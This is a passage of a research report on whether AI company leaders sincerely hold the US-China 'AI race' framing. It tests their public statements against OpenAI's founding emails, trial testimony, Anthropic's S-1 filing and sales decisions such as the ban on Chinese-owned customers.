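She concludes that senators adopted the idea after industry representatives presented it, but her examples don't establish that order. Senator Chris Coons raised the Chinese Communist Party's influence on AI at the first hearing. The two executives she quotes most directly on foreign rivals, from Nvidia and a company that detects deepfakes, testified at later hearings.

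Carvão and colleagues combined close reading with automated text analysis of the Action Plan comments. They found that companies broadly supported American leadership and light regulation but were "far from monolithic", which fits the differences among the four filings. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's filing alone. Raw counts tend to be higher in long documents and don't distinguish passing references from arguments, but this one gives a fair impression because Lehane connected every proposal to China.

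### Whether China is racing the United States

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, has since become the best-known academic critic of the race claim. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the current one is mostly among American companies.

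Chinese policy documents give this view some support. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not made a concerted effort to concentrate the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need.

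This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that Beijing is directing a national sprint to AGI to dominate the world. Altman appears to have made a similar claim in 2017, long before ChatGPT. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch".

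But the race claim in most of the executives' statements requires only that a rival is close behind and trying to overtake, and companies can do that without a government plan for AGI. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. It also quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If official indifference to AGI meant that a country wasn't racing, Krishnan's remark would be evidence that the United States isn't racing either.

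Transformer replies that Chinese companies invest far less, comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft has put into OpenAI. The gap is real, but Zhipu is a small company, so its funding is a poor guide to total Chinese investment. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in support for AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a "broad national effort" that combines state industrial policy with leading companies and a large scientific workforce. Hassabis estimates that Chinese developers have come within months of the frontier, which would be hard to do without a deliberate effort.

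Several scholars take a position between these two. Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, conclude that a competition clearly exists but isn't a classic arms race. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race". Their essay summarises a longer journal article, described in PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, which finds that economic and security interests are mixed with a desire for status, and that governments rarely use the opportunities for cooperation that exist. This account fits the evidence better than either "arms race" or "fiction". It also suggests that prestige is a motive for states as well as for chief executives.

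*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy, disputes the arms-race framing. Its contributors warn that the framing could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise suggests that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. There is a little evidence of this. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference said the first line of America's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

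Export controls may have affected China more than anything an executive said, since they gave Chinese companies a practical reason to develop their own chips and models. Either way, researchers should judge a claim about the AI race by what was true when the speaker made it. Russell told senators in 2023 that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat, but a warning that was exaggerated then could be accurate three years later.

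### Whether the framing changes policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities and civil society, and the researchers did not approach anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which were most relevant. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13.

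Agenda-setting included voluntary safety commitments, workshops for officials and claims that safety conflicts with innovation, as well as talk about China, so the 15 interviews did not necessarily all confirm that talk about China had influence. Wei and colleagues cite one interview, with grantmakers at a foundation, and one press report for the statement that companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulation so that America can win an "AI arms race". Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy.

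The interviewees also disagreed about motives. One thought that some companies could sincerely want to prioritize public safety. A former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to match them. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal, which would have required little extra testing by OpenAI, fits both views.

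Only three interviews discussed using regulation to hold back competitors. In one of them, an economist said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, presumably because the cost already keeps small firms out. This is weak evidence against Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, because the sample wasn't random, the interviews are nearly three years old, and the experts were judging the companies' intentions from outside.

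Research on how much public comments influence regulation is mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies which found that well-resourced businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But it also cites an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, as agencies often cite comments to reject them.

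Tran and colleagues' own study of 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations found that universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. This counts against the idea that companies get their way by giving officials large amounts of technical evidence, at least in public comments. The study didn't measure geopolitical arguments, but Lehane's filing fits the pattern, since he gave no evidence for his warning that investors would fund Chinese projects instead.

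Even when a policy closely matches a company's earlier request, the company may not have caused it, because officials may have held the same view first. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the export controls of October 2022 largely to officials with links to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, had funded CSET. The foundation has close links with Anthropic and, under a new name, is Transformer's main funder. The officials' work came before ChatGPT and before Altman's and Amodei's essays and testimony, though after Altman's reported warning of 2017. Axios reported in January 2025 that senior Biden administration officials had privately treated beating China as the purpose of every move on AI.

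Influence can run from government to industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) concludes from the Action Plan filings that industry has thoroughly "adopted this national security framing". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she's right, even executives who don't care about China have good reason to mention it.

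The campaign against SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one argument. A website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", and the governor vetoed it. But his main stated objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. The warning may have added to opposition to the bill, but the veto alone doesn't show that it did.

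### A study that would compare all five companies

No published study appears to compare OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI over time, though researchers could do so mostly with methods they already use.

Researchers would first collect all of the five leaders' public statements on AI policy since January 2023, along with their companies' official filings. A search for "China" would find only statements that already used the framing, so the collection should include those that mention no other country. Birhane and colleagues' results show how much selection matters, since the claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 24% of the articles that researchers had shared but only 13% of those from Reuters. Researchers would also have to compare statements of the same kind, because Musk talks mostly in interviews and on X while Anthropic publishes long policy documents.

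Coders would then record the following for each passage.

| Item | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Which of the framing's four parts appear | Whether a speaker makes a race claim, a democracy-versus-autocracy claim or both |
| Who mentioned the rival first | Whether the speaker volunteered the subject |
| Any policy request, and whether the speaker ties it to the rival | Which requests depend on the framing |
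| When the company first made that request | Whether it is an earlier request with a new reason |
| Audience and setting | Whether the speaker contradicts himself elsewhere |
| Likely effect of the request on the company's revenue | Whether the speaker is arguing against his own interest |

Different people should judge the last item, from a version without company names, so that their opinion of a company doesn't affect the score.

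At least two people should code each passage independently, and the researchers should report their agreement after allowing for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of passages on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose that each coder finds a race claim in 10% of passages. They would agree on 82% of passages by chance alone (0.1² + 0.9²), so an impressive-sounding 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. Tran and colleagues' coders reached 0.71 for locating citations, which is an easier task than identifying an argument.

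Language models could code thousands of passages cheaply, but researchers would first need to check the results against human coding. The model that Tran and colleagues used found about 90% of the sentences with citations, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that commercial models' assessments of policy vary with the prompt and the model. Using these models can also create a conflict of interest, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI make many of the best ones and are among the five companies being studied. Researchers should repeat the coding with a model from a developer outside the five.

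With the coded passages, they could estimate

log-odds of the framing = company + audience + topic + b₁ × (recent strong Chinese model) + b₂ × (recent political change) + b₃ × (recent funding round or share sale).

A large b₁ would suggest that leaders respond to news about Chinese AI, and a large b₂ or b₃ that they respond to politics or money. R1's release coincided with Trump's second inauguration, so the estimates would depend on events that were further apart, such as the release of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and the midterm elections that November. Comparisons between companies would rest on only five cases, however many passages the researchers coded. A large b₂ could also have an innocent explanation, since a leader who sincerely fears China might speak up most when a new government is deciding what to do.

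## Internal documents, court records and investor filings

Lawsuits, leaks and share sales have exposed some of what AI executives wrote when they didn't expect the public to read it. There is also sworn evidence, as well as recollections that people gave reporters years later. A document from the time reliably shows what someone wrote, but not always what they believed. Recollections are weaker evidence, especially when the person has since fallen out with the company or joined a competitor.

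### OpenAI's founding emails

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives* compiles the emails from the court record and others that OpenAI published in its defence. Each side chose emails that helped its case.

The rival in these emails is nearly always Google. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI and that, if so, he would prefer "someone other than Google" to get there first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran, might start a "Manhattan Project for AI".

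Musk was most afraid of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be terrible because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In January 2018 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who then worked for Musk at Tesla, sent him a count of papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83, and the next-highest institutions, all American universities, had 20 to 30 each. Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* concludes that almost everyone involved in OpenAI was "obsessed with" DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis.

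In both his 2015 email and his 2024 op-ed, Altman argues that someone will build very powerful AI, that the wrong people may do it first, and that a better group should therefore beat them to it. Only the rival changed, from Google to authoritarian governments. A commenter on the email archive suspected that Musk, who complained about Google, would have found similar faults in any competitor. If that is true of the founders generally, they already wanted to build AI before they looked for a dangerous rival.

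A more generous explanation is that they feared anyone having sole control of AI and named whoever seemed closest to it. An email of September 20, 2017, supports this. OpenAI's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". They added that Musk's own terms for a new company would let him become a dictator too. Musk, their largest donor, replied within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Sutskever and Brockman had risked a great deal of money by objecting, which is good evidence that they meant it.

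In the same email they admitted that the prospect of financial returns had been driving their decisions. They also told Altman they didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". Two people who had worked closely with him for almost two years couldn't tell which motive was strongest, so outsiders should be cautious about inferring his motives from his speeches.

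The emails are also relevant to Altman's later change of position on licensing. He wrote in his first message to Musk, in 2015, that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", so he probably didn't invent his 2023 support for regulation to please senators. But a month after that first message, he advised delaying a public letter on regulation until the new laboratory was under way, and suggested presenting it as something he had been thinking about since the laboratory started. He may have believed in regulation and still timed his support to help the organisation.

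OpenAI's leaders could also be strategic about their principles. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI's public announcements at the time presented openness as a benefit to humanity.

### One exchange about China

Only one exchange in the archive mentions China by name as a rival. On July 21, 2017, Musk forwarded a New York Times article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely. He proposed that OpenAI remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company developing AI and hardware in 2018, and become a "government project" at some unknown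 date.

This is the best private evidence that two of OpenAI's founders took China seriously before it was useful to say so in public. But the plan to change course was older than the article, as Musk's word "another" suggests. Eight days earlier, Brockman had written up a meeting at which Musk said that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure. The day before that meeting, Sutskever had sent Musk and Brockman a long memo on how much computing power OpenAI needed. He compared OpenAI's 600 graphics processors with about 100,000 at Google's AI research group and 15,000 to 20,000 at Facebook's, and did not mention any Chinese laboratory. China was therefore an added reason for a plan that already existed, as it would be again in some of the companies' 2025 submissions to the White House.

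The exchange became public because OpenAI (2024) included it in a post arguing that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself. The dispute was over money and control, so neither side's lawyers had much reason to look for emails about China. The published version also has a line blacked out directly below Brockman's three steps. So the founders may have discussed China much more often than the public record shows.

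In the same post, OpenAI told Musk to compete in the market and not in court, then immediately wrote that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI". The lawsuit was between two American companies and their founders, so OpenAI was using American leadership here as an argument against a domestic competitor.

Brockman returned to geopolitics in a January 2018 email advising Musk on how OpenAI could keep the moral high ground. He wrote that it didn't matter who won if everyone died, so OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook and refuse to destroy the world in a close race. The phrase is a Cold War slogan for preferring communist rule to nuclear war. Brockman was partly proposing a message, and no action showed whether he meant it. Still, in a private email he treated loss of control as a greater danger than defeat by a rival. OpenAI's 2025 letter to the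 White House has the opposite emphasis, while the essay he wrote with Altman in November 2026 is close to the email's position.

### What OpenAI reportedly told governments

The New Yorker's April 2026 report on OpenAI's early approaches to governments relies mostly on recollections. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, suggested in 2017 that the company help form an international body so that countries could cooperate on AI safety. Brockman instead talked about playing powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps through a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Staff called this the "countries plan". Hedley summed up its premise as "what if we sold it to Putin?", and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, compared the idea to a prisoner's dilemma.

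OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in how people see OpenAI. Brockman's email about a "government project" confirms that he was thinking about governments that year, but not that he wanted an auction. OpenAI never carried out the plan. If Hedley's account is right, though, one of OpenAI's leaders was willing to discuss selling to the governments that Altman later described as the main danger. Someone firmly committed to the democracy-versus-autocracy claim would presumably have rejected the idea at once.

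The New Yorker also reported that Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that he made similar claims in several meetings and that when officials asked for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things". Altman had compared his own project to the Manhattan Project in 2015, in his first email to Musk.

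If the officials remember correctly, this is more damaging to Altman than anything in his op-ed. The op-ed mostly makes forecasts, which can be wrong without being dishonest. The claim that China had a secret project was a factual claim about the present, and he made it to people who could fund his company. He may have believed a rumour, since China had published an ambitious national plan that July. But someone whose main concern was national security would have wanted the officials to know how weak his information was, because they might otherwise have prepared for the wrong threat.

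### The 2026 trial and OpenAI's internal messages

Musk's case reached a jury in spring 2026, and Altman testified in May. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports mainly on who had funded OpenAI and who expected to own it. Musk testified that he had given about $38 million, far less than the $1 billion he had pledged. Altman said he had contributed $3.75 million and had given early employees equity of his own worth several times that.

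Altman also confirmed that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. In 2023 he had told senators that he owned no equity in the company, which was true only of direct ownership. The indirect interest is probably too small to explain his views on China, but it slightly weakens the argument that he had nothing to gain financially when he asked for licensing.

*How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal Slack messages leaked in October 2026, describes staff pressure on Greg Brockman over his political spending. He had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many state AI laws. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told employees he had no plans to give another $25 million because the matter had become "so much of a distraction".

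This bears only indirectly on the framing and is better evidence of how much influence employees have. The fund has cited competition with China to argue against strict regulation, but Brockman's reported explanation was about the effect on the company, not whether that argument was right. Employees can leave for a competitor, so executives have to persuade them too, and may write even internal messages partly to keep them.

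### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

The best-known leak from Anthropic is a memo that Amodei sent to staff in July 2025, which WIRED published in part. In it, he explained why Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He acknowledged that taking the money would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it, but wrote that it was difficult "to run a business on" the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success.

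The memo contains both the geopolitical argument and the commercial one. Amodei told employees that he still opposed building large training centres in the Gulf, because authoritarian governments that controlled part of the AI supply chain could use it for military advantage or as leverage over democracies. He distinguished this from funding that gave the funder no control. He had made the same argument about supply chains to senators and the White House. This consistency is some evidence of sincerity, although he had reason to reassure employees, many of whom joined because of the company's stated principles.

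Amodei's distinction is reasonable but hard to maintain, because an investor with no formal power can still influence a company that hopes for more money in the next round. He acknowledged this risk himself. He also argued that Anthropic could support a rule against something and, without contradicting itself, reluctantly do it once everyone else did. He meant other AI companies willing to take the money, so competition among American companies led Anthropic to accept funds from autocracies. Anthropic said it would use the money to stay at the frontier, where Amodei thinks democracies need to be.

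### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is meant to sell shares and avoid lawsuits, so it deals mostly with commercial matters. It is most useful when compared with what Amodei said on the same subjects elsewhere.

*The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarises the passages on China in Anthropic's investor filing. One risk listed there is that stricter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places develop and release products faster. This is close to the argument that Altman and Zuckerberg have made against regulation, whereas Amodei has asked for more of it. The warning is compatible with his requests, because a rule can be worth having even if it hurts the company. It also makes them slightly more credible, since Anthropic has told investors that regulation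 could hurt it, although lawyers put similar warnings in most filings.

Much of the rest concerns governments rather than Chinese competitors. Washington could bar Anthropic from serving customers linked to China, and Beijing could retaliate. Export controls on chips, which Amodei wants to tighten, could change the price and terms of computing power. A conflict over Taiwan could disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years. The Commerce Department could again restrict Anthropic's own models, as it did in June 2026. Anthropic, which urges the government to enforce export controls strictly, also disclosed that its own export compliance hadn't always been effective, that it had voluntarily reported violations, and that outsiders had got around its controls.

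Anthropic also described China as an attacker, repeating in a filing its conclusion, held with "high confidence", that a hacking group backed by the Chinese state had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations in September 2025. A few of the attempts succeeded. CTB with Zhou Zhou point out that this attribution is Anthropic's own. But the company had already published it, and repeating it in a filing exposed Anthropic to lawsuits if it knew the claim was false.

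The passage on distillation bears directly on motive. Shultz (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that distillation as Amodei describes it is a commercial concern, not a threat to national security. Anthropic told investors it could be both, because copying could make its products less distinctive and let competitors charge less, and could also reproduce dangerous capabilities without the safeguards. In his public essay in September, Amodei presented the crackdown mainly as a way to preserve the democracies' lead. Readers also needed to know about the commercial benefit to Anthropic.

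### Safety, growth and control in the filing

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) found larger differences on safety. He says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats aligning AI with human intentions as a fairly ordinary problem, and plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. He adds that it would pace development only if the whole industry did. He describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

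Amodei had called for limits on self-improvement six weeks earlier. He could answer that a company can prepare for it while asking for a law that would slow everyone down, and his essay had said that coordination was necessary. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's reason for pursuing self-improvement is that other companies will. In the essays, American companies could slow down only as far as they could without falling behind China. For investors, the danger was falling behind commercial rivals, which leaves less room to slow down because those rivals are closer.

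The financial commitments also give Anthropic a strong reason to grow. By Mowshowitz's count, it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate it would earn $67.2 billion a year, and the commitments would equal almost twelve years of revenue. They are spread over several years, and the company has $131 billion on hand, but it can't meet them without growing quickly. Even executives who sincerely believed in slowing down would face this pressure. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, and cites as evidence that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

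Anthropic's governance will make later evidence about the founders' motives easier to interpret. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A special share will give a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while an independent trust can generally elect a majority of the directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't force the founders to abandon a safety policy. If the founders abandon one, they will find it hard to blame shareholders, although they could still blame competition.

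Nolan notes that the risk factors also include the Pentagon and Amodei's own reputation, so Anthropic has told investors that its chief executive's public profile could cost them money. This suggests that some of his criticisms of the government were risky, even though the company's valuation rose sharply while he was making them.

### SpaceX's rivals are also its customers

SpaceX published its financial information in late May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). Its AI revenue figure also includes the social network X, so it is a poor measure of how well xAI's models compete. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a research report for investors, reports that Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX's xAI division and that either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. It estimates that an emergency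 move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

Musk can therefore earn money when a competitor's models succeed, and could seriously disrupt that competitor at short notice. His willingness to supply Anthropic is consistent with wanting American companies to beat China, because the chips help an American developer whichever company owns them, but it is equally consistent with having spare computing power to sell. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes the "race" that matters to investors as one among American companies, with Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, and Google raising $80 billion to catch up.

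### Wynn-Williams's testimony about Meta

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on April 9, 2025, partly about events she had witnessed. She said that Facebook had worked with the Chinese Communist Party on censorship tools while trying to enter the Chinese market, and that from 2015 it had briefed Chinese officials on new technologies, including AI, to help China compete with American companies. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and said that Mark Zuckerberg's interest in China had been public for years and that Meta doesn't operate its services there today.

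The dispute is partly about what counts as doing business in China. Wynn-Williams described an $18 billion Chinese business. This is consistent with Meta's annual report for 2024, which lists $18.35 billion in revenue from China, about 11% of the total. Meta's services are unavailable in China, as the company said, and almost all of this revenue comes from Chinese companies advertising to people in other countries.

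Her claim about AI is weaker. She linked the early briefings directly to the Chinese military's use of Llama, but Facebook had fired her in 2017, six years before Llama existed. Chinese researchers could download the model, so they didn't need the briefings. She was also promoting a book critical of the company, though she would have taken a serious risk by lying under oath.

Even without that claim, Facebook's history with China makes Zuckerberg's motives hard to judge. In the mid-2010s the company wanted access to the Chinese market and was apparently willing to discuss censorship to get it. Zuckerberg began warning about Chinese competition in 2018, when that prospect was fading. He may have learned from the experience what the Chinese government was like, or he may have had less to lose by criticising it. Outsiders can't separate these explanations because his commercial interests and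 his message changed so close together.

### Google's leaks

In 2018 The Intercept published leaked documents about Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. Google abandoned the project after employees and politicians protested. Hassabis didn't run Google's search business, so the documents are evidence of Google's interests, not his.

Later leaks are more useful for identifying rivals. In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google researcher warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage and that open-source developers, many of them building on Meta's Llama, were overtaking both. He was not an executive and was giving his own opinion. In February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Hassabis told a staff meeting that the Chinese company had understated its costs and that Google had what it needed to keep its lead, according to CNBC. He was similarly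 sceptical in public that month. His remarks to staff were milder than the blog post on democratic leadership that he had co-signed days earlier, but did not contradict it.

### Whether the main rival changed

| Date | Evidence | Kind | Main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | OpenAI emails | Documents | Google and DeepMind; China in one exchange |
| 2017 | Altman's meetings with intelligence officials | Reported recollection | China |
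| May 2023 | Google researcher's memo | Leaked document | Open-source developers |
| February 2025 | Hassabis to Google staff | Reported remarks | DeepSeek, in answer to a question |
| July 2025 | Amodei's memo to staff | Leaked document | Other AI companies; authoritarian governments as a danger |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's S-1 | Legal filing | Other AI companies; China mainly as a legal, supply and security risk |

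In the documents, the main competitors have remained other companies, while China has become more prominent as a danger. The clearest exception is Altman's reported warning in 2017, which is the only case where he was asking the listener for government money.

The documents count against the claim that China is what makes each company hurry. When Musk, Sutskever and Amodei explained privately why they needed more money or computing power, they mostly pointed to American competitors. The leaders' public fears about China may still be sincere. A company's staff and investors need to know who might take its customers, and until recently that was seldom a Chinese company. Someone could compete with Google and still believe that a Chinese lead would be worse than a Google one.

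Almost all the emails also date from before 2020, when no Chinese laboratory was close to the frontier, so even a leader who was sincerely worried about China would have had little reason to discuss one. Internal messages from the weeks after R1's release would be a much better test of sincerity. OpenAI's public language would look sincere if its leaders wrote to one another about the Communist Party as they did to the White House, but more like a way to promote old policy requests if they wrote mainly about lower prices and lost customers.

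## What the companies did when the framing and their revenue conflicted

Few internal messages from after R1's release are public, so the companies' conduct is the best available evidence of whether their leaders mean what they say about China and autocracy. A decision is a good test of this if acting on the framing would mean giving up revenue the company could otherwise earn, with no other advantage in return. No decision since 2023 fully meets these conditions, but some come much closer than others.

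Anthropic appears in more of the cases than its competitors. It has refused more business for stated political reasons, but it also publicises its refusals, and a company that quietly turned down a Chinese customer would get no credit for it.

### Customers in China and Chinese-owned customers

American AI companies mostly don't serve users inside China. ChatGPT and Anthropic's commercial services were unavailable there by September 2025, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). OpenAI had started blocking Chinese developers from its API in July 2024. This fits the framing that an authoritarian rival shouldn't get help from American models, but the block cost OpenAI little revenue. Companies need Beijing's approval to offer AI services to the Chinese public, and Beijing was unlikely to approve an uncensored ChatGPT. Businesses in China could also keep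 buying OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service.

Anthropic went further on September 4, 2025, when *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred companies that are more than 50% Chinese-owned, directly or indirectly, from using its services, wherever they operate. Until then, a Chinese firm could get access through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also worried that they would use distillation to improve their own models and "compete globally" with American companies, which is a commercial reason as well as a geopolitical one.

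An Anthropic executive estimated that blocking sales to Chinese firms would cost the company in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Amodei later said "several hundred million dollars", without saying over what period. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then a little over $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million to $300 million would have been about 4% to 6% of it. Both estimates of the loss come from Anthropic, which benefits if the loss looks large.

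The true sacrifice was probably smaller. Some of the customers were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and serving them could have endangered Anthropic's government business. CTB with Zhou Zhou note that a Justice Department rule had restricted the transfer of certain data to parties linked to China since April 2025. Washington might also have banned the sales anyway.

But Anthropic's competitors had similar reasons to cut off Chinese-owned customers. In October 2025 Anthropic said it was the only frontier company that restricted sales to these customers. If the ban had been good business overall, at least one competitor would probably have copied it, so the ban is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about China.

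The ban is weaker evidence that Anthropic objects to autocracy in general, because it applies to America's adversaries and not to every undemocratic country. Anthropic describes the banned places as "authoritarian regions", but it sells Claude in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both monarchies without competitive national elections.

### Anthropic and Nvidia

Anthropic's support for chip controls is, on its own, a poor test of whether it would put its framing ahead of revenue, because the controls hinder its Chinese competitors and don't reduce its own sales. The risk for Anthropic is that its support could anger Nvidia, which supplies it with chips and opposes most of the controls.

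Anthropic and Nvidia quarrelled publicly in the spring of 2025. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to strengthen the diffusion rule and warned about smuggling, including processors hidden in prosthetic baby bumps and packed with live lobsters. Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". However, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. His statement supports Anthropic's claim that smuggling was a real problem. Senators from both parties also pressed him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

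One of its other claims was exaggerated. It wrote that computing power doubles every two years and that by 2027 countries with older chips could face training costs ten times higher. At that rate, the gap after t years is

gap = 2^(t/2),

and it takes about 6.6 years to reach ten. A country would have to be using chips from 2020 to fall that far behind by 2027. With chips from 2022, closer to what DeepSeek used for V3, the gap would be a little under six. China's own chipmakers are also improving, which narrows it further.

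Anthropic was more careful that July, when the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 again. It conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but objected that no Chinese chip matched the H20's fast memory and that Huawei couldn't produce enough chips. The concession slightly weakened its case, and a lobbyist who cared only about winning might have left it out.

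Anthropic kept arguing for limits on chip sales to China after it had more to lose by doing so. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Within weeks Chhabra (2025), representing Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In January 2026 Amodei called the sales that Nvidia wanted "crazy", and Semafor pointed out that Nvidia was a major Anthropic investor. Parekh observes that Amodei and Nvidia's Huang have disagreed over China throughout 2026.

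Amodei took a fairly small risk, because Nvidia would have had trouble punishing Anthropic. Anthropic also runs its models on chips from Google and Amazon, and Nvidia would damage its own investment in Anthropic by withholding chips. Nvidia doesn't appear to have retaliated.

### What other companies wanted from export rules

Other companies' positions also matched their business interests. A Senate proposal in late 2025 would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting to China. Nvidia opposed it, while Microsoft and Amazon, which buy large numbers of chips, supported it, according to The Wall Street Journal. In August 2025, Altman told reporters that his instinct was that export controls don't work, five months after Lehane had proposed extending them. By then, OpenAI was planning a large data centre abroad.

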